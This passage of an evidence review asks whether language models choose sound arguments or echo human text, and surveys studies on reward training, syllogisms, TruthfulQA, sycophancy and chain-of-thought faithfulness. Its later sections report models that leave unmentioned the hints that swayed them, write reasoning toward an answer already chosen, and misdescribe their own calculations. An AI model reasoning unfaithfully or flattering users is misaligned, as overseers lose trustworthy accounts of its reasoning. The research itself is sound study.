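A simple calculation shows how much training on easier problems might help with a harder one. Suppose a problem needs three independent steps, and a base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It solves the problem once in a million attempts on average, so it would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Now suppose training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%. If it stays as accurate when it combines the steps, it solves the whole problem 73% of the time.

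It is hard to say whether that reasoning was "already there". Each step was there, and the whole chain was too if one success in a million attempts counts. Yue and colleagues accept that with enough attempts even random tokens would spell out a correct solution. They rely on base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a sensible practical limit. But it makes the difference between creating reasoning and selecting it a matter of degree, and where one ends and the other begins depends partly on how many attempts researchers can run.

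### Putting known skills together

The calculation assumed that a model which has learned three steps can combine them. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reward can teach this, using artificial transformations of strings of letters. The model first learned to apply f and g separately, then had to work out f(g(x)). They conclude that during training by reward, models acquire new skills by combining old ones, much as people do. They recommend teaching a base model the basic skills first and then using reward for the advanced ones.

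*OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reward on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases failed at problems that required two together. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

Prior exposure may explain part of the difference. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the researchers trained models first on worked examples, then by reward on chains of three to five small algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. Models that had seen worked examples of two-problem chains learned to solve the longer chains through reward training. Those that had seen only single problems did not improve, although they could solve every part. The researchers say this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues, and that some examples of composition seem essential in their setting.

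*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training a model on single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while training it on the combined tasks also improves the single skills. We would expect OMEGA's result if combining skills is itself a skill that a model has to practise before it can extend it.

The extension from two parts to five is the most interesting result for the borrowed-soundness claim. The examples taught the model what it means to pass on a result, but none showed a chain of five, and nobody marked the intermediate steps. The model seems to have applied a learned procedure to a longer problem.

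The dispute has remained unresolved through 2026. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* still assumes that reward typically reinforces existing paths. *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) still sorts problems into those that training made a model forget and those that the model newly solves, based on 256 attempts at each. Its models have at most 3 billion parameters. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the model that found the unit distance proof, because they don't have its base model.

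### Copying a reasoner's working

Developers can also train a small model to predict a stronger model's chains of thought, which is called distillation. This is closer to the echoing that sceptics describe, since the small model learns by imitating text. Yet Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its base model at every k they tried. By their measure, distillation gave the model reasoning that it didn't have before, while training by reward did not.

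In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether students, models trained to copy a teacher model's chains of thought, learn to reason like the teacher or only to sound like it. Earlier research had found that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. Hu and colleagues therefore compared the length of models' chains of thought with human reaction times in arithmetic, logic and everyday judgement. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, which had learned by reward. For six students, the average correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34 after they were trained to copy R1's chains.

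Hu and colleagues conclude that the students picked up the teacher's wordiness without learning when a problem needs more work. They suggest that copying gives every token equal weight, whether it is filler or the crucial step, whereas training by reward keeps a long chain only if it helps the model reach the right answer. But GRPO also gives every token in a solution the same advantage. It can favour the crucial step only over many solutions, because that step appears more often in successes than in failures, while filler appears equally often in both.

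The paper also reports that the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per right answer as before, and interprets this as the students lengthening every solution equally, however hard the problem. The figure comes from comparing six models' averages, so it is weak evidence of how any one model handles easy and hard problems. R1 is also much larger than its students, and size may explain some of the difference in correlation.

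An argument can be unsound even if a model writes at length where people think slowly. After the student models learned by copying, their average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, and the weakest student went from 50% to 81% on syllogisms, even though they spread their effort less like people do than before. This result supports the view that copying and reward teach different things, but it is poor evidence that a model that learns by copying can't reason.

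### What the reward contributes

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information. In the GRPO experiment by Yue and colleagues, each training step used 128 problems with eight solutions each, so 450 steps produced 460,800 rewards. That is at most 58 kilobytes, about as much as 10,000 words of plain text. The rewards can't have contained the steps of the solutions, so the model must have supplied those. But a few bits can select precisely, since 20 are enough to pick out one possibility in a million.

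Yue and colleagues' finding supports the sceptic's claim that reward merely selects reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model borrowed the soundness of that reasoning from humans. They locate the reasoning in the base model, not in the text it read, and a base model can write solutions that no one has written before. The sceptic also has to assume that whatever a base model can write owes its soundness to human authors, which the experiments on reward don't test. If Yuan and colleagues are right, the claim of borrowed soundness is harder to defend, because a model would be reaching new combinations guided only by whether its final answer was correct.

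The claim that models can't choose which reasoning to reproduce depends on how a model selects after training, without the checking program to guide it. In the GRPO experiment, the model's first-attempt success rate on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%. Because the problems were new, it can't have remembered which answers had passed, so the training had changed how it selects. But it may still be selecting for something that only correlates with being right, such as a careful style or a reliable format.

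## Whether models favour the sounder of two arguments

To test the claim that models can't choose which reasoning to reproduce, we need cases where the sounder argument isn't also the popular or believable one, such as a popular belief that is false or an invalid argument for something true. The claim predicts that models will fail in these cases by favouring the popular or believable argument.

### Popular errors

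The questions on which Professor Smith made a model more truthful came from a test called TruthfulQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions so that some people would get them wrong because of a common misconception. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this kind of answer an imitative falsehood, meaning one that is false but likely, given what people have written. The larger models did worse on this test but better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. With the Professor Smith prompt, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

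This fits the no-choice claim well, since a better imitator should repeat misconceptions more reliably. The scores are harder to interpret, because Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for it, and counted "No comment" as a true answer. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the human participant's.

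The trend later reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, was probably close to human level at choosing between a true answer and a false one. Even base models now seem to improve with size, but they score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on the answers.

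High scores could also come from style. *Gaming TruthfulQA* reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version was meant to fix this, but *Judging by the Cover* finds that six surface features, such as how much an answer hedges and whether it opens with a negation, still help separate its true answers from its false ones. So a model could do fairly well by preferring answers that sound like corrections of a myth.

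*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests more directly whether a model responds to what is true or to what sounds true. The prompt gives examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model must then judge surprising claims, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that has picked up "sounds true" from the examples will get these wrong. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, and they didn't steadily move towards truth with more training. This suggests that a base model can separate the two at some points in pretraining, but that learning to predict text doesn't reliably make it do so.

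### An invalid argument with a believable conclusion

A model can memorise facts about mirrors, so arguments about invented or neutral subjects make a better test. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example:

- All students read.
- Some people who read also write essays.
- Therefore some students write essays.

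The conclusion is true in real life, and people often call the argument valid. It is invalid if the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose that Ann and Ben are the only students, and that both read but neither writes essays. Cleo, a journalist, does both. Both premises are now true, but no student writes essays, so the argument is invalid. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the same form and flaw, but people are much less likely to call this version valid.

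Lampinen and colleagues wrote new syllogisms of this kind and gave them to people and to models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. People and models were both strongly inclined to accept an argument with a believable conclusion, whether or not it was valid. Most of the models were still somewhat sensitive to the logic.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the two influences separately, using 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 pairs of premises. The models either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. Their accuracy was:

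| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

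They define the **content effect** as the average advantage that believability gives when it points to the right verdict. For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, this is

½ × [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] ≈ 0.35

The effect would be 1 for a judge who went only by believability and 0 for one who went only by validity. With a chain of thought, it fell to about 0.10 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.01 for Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

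Even the direct answers count against the claim that models can't choose which reasoning to reproduce. When the conclusion was unbelievable, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 61% of the valid syllogisms but only 2% of the invalid ones. Believability was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The model may have learned from textbooks which forms are valid, but it still favours the better argument.

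Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the networks for the source of the bias. To find a direction in a network's internal space that corresponds to "valid", they averaged its internal states for syllogisms it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. They found a direction for "true" in the same way, using single statements. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to the network's state could change its verdict from invalid to valid. A correction that separated the two directions reduced the bias and raised accuracy. So the models made the kind of mistake that the no-choice claim predicts, but the cause was interference between two representations, one of which the claim implies the models lack.

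Smaller models do worse. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on syllogisms, found a strong content effect in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. To counter it, the system had the model translate each syllogism into a formula and used a theorem prover to check whether it was valid. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) also uses formal verification to counter this bias. Such systems can be very reliable, but the prover selects the valid arguments, so their scores are little evidence of which arguments the model favours.

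### More logical than people, with some of the same fallacies

If a model only reproduced the conclusions that people draw, it should reason about as well as people do. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, compared PaLM 2 base models with 139 people. They used neutral subjects, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that the believability of a conclusion gave no help. On the 27 pairs of premises from which a conclusion follows, people were right about half the time, and the best model about 75% of the time. For example, "Some bakers are artists" and "No bakers are chemists" together imply that some artists are not chemists. People did barely better than chance on premises of this form, while the two larger models did much better.

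A sceptic could fairly reply that people write more carefully than they answer questions in an online experiment, so beating the participants doesn't prove that the models improved on their training texts. The mistakes that models share with people support the sceptic more directly. Given "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists but not artists. People gave this answer only 3% of the time. The models also made such mistakes consistently, and the larger models were slightly more prone to them.

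The models did worst on the other 37 pairs of premises, where the right answer is "nothing follows". People are also reluctant to give this answer, but less so than the models, which hardly ever gave it and so had an accuracy close to zero on those pairs. A model that scored 75% on the first 27 pairs and zero on these 37 would score about 32% overall. Over-abduction, Floridi and colleagues' term for the habit of offering a conclusion when none is justified, describes this failure better than imitation of human errors does. Eisape and colleagues got the models to give the right answer by asking in a different way, so part of the failure came from the prompt.

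### When training texts contradict each other

A model that can judge arguments might also learn more from good texts than from bad ones. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with made-up names for famous people. A model of 2.8 billion parameters was trained on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the new name and "qwerty" is a meaningless tag that stands for a source. Other texts contained questions and answers about xyz. Definitions with one tag always fitted these answers, such as that xyz was a queen, while definitions with a second tag never did.

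The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags, this time without any questions. Although nothing in this second round of training rewarded the model for favouring either source, its answers about the new names then drew more on definitions from the source that had been reliable. The difference was small but consistent. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones.

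One result doesn't fit, and the researchers don't know why. When they asked the model directly who a new name stood for, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those from the reliable source.

The model selected sources by their record, which consisted only of agreement with other texts. If those texts had shared an error, the model would presumably have learned to trust the sources that repeated it. A definition also contains no argument to assess. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore show that training on text can produce something like trust, but this kind of trust would have favoured the experts who condemned Galileo.

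Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, took sources out of the experiment altogether. His training texts solved each of 5,000 mathematics problems twice, once correctly and once with an error, in the same format. A model that only reproduced frequencies should give half of its probability to each side. The usual way of measuring a preference for truth hides this. If the error can take 12 forms, such a model gives 50% to the right solution and about 4% to each wrong one, so the right solution beats any single wrong one without any preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the possible errors:

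share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …]

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share of the probability. The usual comparison with a single error would have put the model's success at 87%. Smaller models gave the correct solution a share below 50%, partly because they gave probability to wrong solutions that had never appeared in training.

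When the errors all followed one false rule, such as never changing the sign of a term moved across the equals sign, the preference disappeared. The share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and nearer to 50% after adjusting for solution length. Models did slightly prefer the truth to one false rule of a different kind, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He also withdrew his theory that models prefer the truth because it is easier to compress, since his follow-up experiments did not support it.

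The no-choice claim predicts a share of 50% in both conditions. This prediction was correct for the consistent false rule but off by nine points for the random errors. Even that difference may reflect a preference for regularity, since the true answers were also the more regular ones. But Krestnikov's texts contained only mathematics problems, so his false rules never conflicted with anything else. In ordinary text, a false rule of arithmetic would conflict with receipts, recipes and football tables. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether such conflicts lead models to favour the truth. It does suggest that models would struggle to favour the truth over a false theory as consistent as Ptolemy's astronomy.

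Sources within a prompt can also conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models prefer information from more credible sources, but that repeating a less credible source's information can reverse this preference. Instructions in the prompt don't reliably prevent the reversal, though extra training can. This failure closely fits the claim that models can't choose which reasoning to reproduce, because repeating information adds no evidence for it.

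### Weighing evidence

Floridi and colleagues hold that a model only samples from what was plausible beforehand and doesn't revise it based on evidence. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) tests something close to this with a guessing game. Pressing any of four buttons turns on a red or green light. One button gives red 90% of the time, and the other three do so half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is the odd one out.

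Suppose button A has been pressed three times and has given red each time. The likelihood of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 if A is the odd one out, and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is any of the others. All four were equally probable at the start, so the probability of A is now

0.729 / (0.729 + 3 × 0.125) ≈ 0.66

The sequence of lights is random, so there is no popular answer for a model to repeat. Human players were right in about 61% of games, and so was the best model, GPT-5 mini. The leading reasoning models used the evidence they had collected as well as people did, and sometimes better, but they were worse than skilled players at deciding which button to press next. Models that wrote little or no reasoning hardly improved in longer games, so they seem to have ignored much of the additional evidence. Floridi and colleagues' account fits those models well, but not the reasoning models.

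### Bad arguments from other people

Floridi and colleagues cite *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models lack a check on their own reasoning. In the experiment, one model tried to persuade another of 200 claims on controversial subjects, such as whether declawing a cat should be illegal. In some debates, a helper model rewrote the persuader's arguments to include fallacies. GPT-3.5 was persuaded 41% more often by fallacious arguments than by logical ones, and GPT-4 was persuaded 69% more often.

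This is worse than the no-choice claim requires, since a judge who couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones would give in equally often to both if they were equally persuasive in other respects. But the fallacies probably were more persuasive, since people use appeals to emotion and authority because they work. The helper was also free to invent facts, which the debater had no way to look up, and an argument from an invented fact can be valid. Floridi and colleagues add that the models often accepted fallacies unless a prompt asked for criticism. But the debater in this experiment already had instructions to think critically and analyse the claims meticulously, so instructions of that kind evidently weren't enough for models of 2023.

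*Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) uses questions with known answers, so it is easier to say when a model ought to change its mind than it is on a question like declawing cats. In one example, a model correctly picks the date of the first train in America, and the persuader then cites an invented white paper that calls this date a myth. DeepSeek-V3 resisted such fallacies better than GPT-4. Both models are now old, so the comparison is better evidence that resistance varies between models than that current models are resistant.

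The same paper asked the two models to argue for given answers and had a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether the arguments were logically sound. The judge approved 25% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments for wrong answers and 9% of GPT-4's. In the strict sense, a sound argument has true premises and valid steps, so its conclusion can't be false. The judge must therefore have applied a looser standard or made mistakes. Using a model as the judge also assumes that models can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, which is the ability in dispute.

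Resistance to fallacies is a poor measure on its own, since a model that never changed its answer would resist them all. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing each question with both good and bad reasons to change the answer. Suppose one model switches in 80% of the cases where it should and 70% of those where it shouldn't, while another switches in 60% and 10%. The first follows more good corrections, but mostly because it is easy to persuade. The second is much better at distinguishing good reasons from bad ones, an ability that models lack according to the no-choice claim.

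Debates can test this ability directly, because the judge hears an argument for each side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Weaker models acting as judges picked the right answer about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half without the debate. The judges had to rely on the arguments, so they must have responded to something more common on the true side. They may have responded partly to the quotations rather than the logic, because software confirmed which quotations were genuine, and the debater with the true answer can usually find better ones.

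Training can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it puts agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. Floridi and colleagues cite research by Mrinank Sharma and others in which people often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. If developers train a model on people's ratings, they reward agreement along with accuracy. A model that drops a correct answer when a user objects may therefore still be able to tell that the objection is bad. One could test this by showing the model the same objection as part of a discussion between two strangers, much as Trouche and Mercier disguised people's own arguments.

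### Checking its own attempts

A model's own attempts at a problem also compete with one another. In the earlier example, a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and makes one popular error the other 60%, so a vote among its samples picks the error. Now suppose the model reviews each solution, and accepts 80% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then

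(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 64%

A reviewer that accepted right and wrong solutions equally often would leave the share at 40%. The improvement therefore measures how well the reviewer selects sound solutions, although some of it could come from recognising a reliable style. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues call a measure of this kind the generation-verification gap. They found that a version of it grows with the amount of pretraining computation. Reviewing helped little with factual questions, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it.

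An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by Jie Huang and colleagues, found that models often became less accurate when they reviewed and revised their answers without outside help. Some previous studies had reported improvements, but they had used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the improvements came from that outside check.

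A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a model can't recognise errors. Suppose it gets 90% of problems right at first. On review it spoils 10% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones. It then has

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%

The model's accuracy has fallen by six points, even though it corrects wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A request to look for mistakes may also imply that there are some, which raises the problem of sycophancy again.

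Developers have since trained models to check proofs. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model to find flaws in written proofs. It then used this model's verdicts to reward a second model for writing proofs, and for finding and fixing flaws in them before submitting them. Neither step used a proof checker such as Lean. The first model learned from proofs that experts had marked, so a sceptic can say that people supplied its standard of soundness. That would support the borrowed-soundness claim but not the no-choice claim, because a model that correctly applies a borrowed standard to new proofs does prefer the better ones.

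The best-documented successes in mathematics don't show whether models can recognise the sounder of two arguments unaided. The models that attempted Bloom's 68 problems had Lean to check their proofs, and outsiders can't confirm that the model behind the unit distance proof worked without a checker.

The problem about the town of 900 people suggests that a model's own checks tend to miss errors that lead to believable answers. The base model started again when it got an absurd result, but it didn't catch two false additions that led to a plausible one. This is a single example from a small model, but it looks like the content effect in the model's own work. A researcher could test for it by planting errors in a model's solutions, some leading to absurd answers and others to plausible ones, and comparing how often the model finds each kind.

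## Whether the reasoning a model writes decides its answer

A pupil who copies an answer from a neighbour can still write correct working above it, but the working isn't why the pupil gave that answer. If a model's chain of thought likewise doesn't determine its answer, a sound chain is no evidence that the model prefers sound arguments.

A chain of thought is **faithful** if it describes what led the model to its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the question, altering or deleting steps, training models on the wrong chains, or reading the network's internal states. A chain can fail the hint test and still decide the answer. For example, a hint may lead a model to write a slanted argument that doesn't mention the hint, and that argument then leads it to the hinted answer.

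### Hints that go unmentioned

The hint test in *CRoS* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The score is the share of switches to that wrong answer in which the model acknowledges the hint's influence in its chain of thought. For example, 20 acknowledgements in 50 switches would give 40%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a multiple-choice version on 12 reasoning models with public weights. He used 498 questions, many in graduate-level science, and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Young took the hints from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic, which by his account found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

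These percentages depend on how the chains are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 chains in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The differences between hints are more informative. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that is typical, readers are least likely to learn that a model was given a hint when its reasoning is sound and its answer is right.

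*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how much each step of a model's written reasoning changes its chance of reaching its final answer. When the prompt contained a cue, such as an expert's opinion, usually no step made much difference. But in an analysis of how models arrive at wrong answers, only 1–3% of responses from ordinary models and 12.4% from a reasoning model were fixed from the start. So a model may ignore its written reasoning when the prompt suggests an answer, but rely on it much more otherwise.

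### The same question asked both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains of thought without planting hints. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether one place is south of another and the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, writing that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also wrongly denied that the salt flat is south of the river, writing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

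A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. A base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a rate of 3.25%, so post-training can't be the only cause.

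Perhaps the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls, and the answer then follows from those facts. This could explain many of the pairs, since in about half of them the model changed only its facts, for instance by giving a film two different release dates. It can't explain the roughly 18% in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Still, the low rates for the best models suggest that such leanings seldom decide their answers to simple factual questions.

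Arcuschin and colleagues also studied problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Only n = 1 works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a = 1 and b = 2 for n = 2, found no whole number c, and claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. In a new conversation, the same model judged this step to be invalid, so it had written an argument that it could recognise as bad. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often.

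### Steps that make no difference

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test that cuts off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and prompts the model to answer immediately. If that answer matches the one given after the full reasoning, the model had probably reached it before writing the remaining sentences.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measure the effect of single steps. They slightly change the numbers in a step, ask for the answer immediately, and see how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

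score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they aren't. The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. The model hardly needs this step when the earlier ones are intact, but it can use the step when they aren't.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it, which is good evidence that the models were using part of what they wrote.

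Because the model has to answer immediately, the method may also miss a step whose only effect is to lead the model to a better approach later in the chain.

Readers can't easily tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 and recorded which deletions changed a later sentence. Eighty people then tried to pick, from four sentences, the one that had influenced the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem about a runner's sprints, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which contains no facts about the problem. But the models could easily solve these problems, so many of the deletions may have changed only the order in which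 a model set out its working.

### Irrelevant records and rows of dots

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. (Kambhampati, who proposed the idea of approximate retrieval, led the group.) Some networks learned to write out the record of a search by A*, a standard method, before giving a path. Others were trained with records from a different maze from the one to be solved. The table gives their accuracy after training on mazes without loops.

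| Text before each path in training | Mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| The correct record | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| The record for another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

So a record with no connection to the maze helped at least as much as the right one. Reward training didn't tie the record more closely to the path either. In a network trained on the correct records for cave-like mazes, it raised accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is unsurprising, since the reward depended only on the path. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages faithful chains of thought.

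*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that the benefit comes from a consistent pattern in the training data, whatever the pattern means. But a network trained on mismatched records gains nothing from using their content. A language model learns from text in which earlier sentences usually do bear on later ones, so using them improves its predictions. The experiment therefore shows that an irrelevant chain can help, but not that models don't use relevant ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also call a record invalid if it contains even one illegal operation, and a record can run to thousands of tokens. Even so, 97.7% of the correct paths through familiar mazes had a valid record. The figure fell to 51.8% for the longest searches.

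In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) went further and replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. Their network had to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each column is added separately and only the last digit is kept. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A network with 34 million parameters solved every such problem with dots but failed on the longer lists without them. It can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, then look for a third number that brings the sum to zero.

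The network learned to use the dots only because its training also included chains that wrote out those pairs. It didn't learn to use them when each step in the chains depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests, but later models gain a little. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy at adding two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%. On a task about the positions of letters, dots raised its accuracy from 61% to 70%.

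### What a written step can do that a dot cannot

Following a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps is easy if you note the ball's position after each swap. A transformer that answers immediately must process the whole list in a fixed number of layers. Problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, given certain kinds of component, belong to a class called TC⁰. Most computer scientists believe that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰ for lists of unlimited length. Nobody has proved this, and the claim that a chain of thought adds power here depends on that conjecture, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out.

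When a transformer writes "cup 3", the result of its last layer goes back into its first layer as input, so it can use that result to work out the next swap. A dot is the same token whatever the network has worked out, so it can't carry a result back. Pfau and colleagues explain that even a very large number of dots leaves a transformer inside TC⁰, because dots let it do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer whose chain grows in proportion to the input can solve every problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve in one reading, including the cup problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that a transformer with a chain of unlimited length can imitate any computer program, using the written tokens as its memory.

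So if the conjecture is true, a model that reliably solves very long problems of this kind must be using the content of what it writes. That content could in principle be a code that people can't read.

Real models do improve at judging arguments when they write a chain of reasoning. In the syllogism tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues, writing one removed most of Qwen2.5-32B's bias towards believable conclusions. The small gains from dots suggest that such a large improvement comes mostly from the words. But those gains were measured on other models and tasks, so a fair comparison would give the same model the same syllogisms with a row of dots as long as the chain.

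### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network out of features, which are units that respond to recognisable things such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They used the substitute to form hypotheses about how the model reached an output, then tested them by suppressing or activating the features in the original network.

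When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". So the answer depended on an intermediate step that the model never wrote down, although the model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and these also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers replaced the planned word with a different one in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the new word 70% of the time. A model can therefore plan ahead even though it chooses one token at a time. But a model that can write towards a planned rhyme could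 also write towards a conclusion it has already chosen.

In the clearest example of this, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate, and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when it is about 0.76. When the suggested answer was different, the model wrote a different cosine to match. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, which the model can find, it computed the square root of 64 and reached the correct result whatever answer the person had suggested.

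The model can also misdescribe a calculation it does correctly. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the size of the sum and separately worked out that the last digit must be 5. When asked how it got 95, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in a different way.

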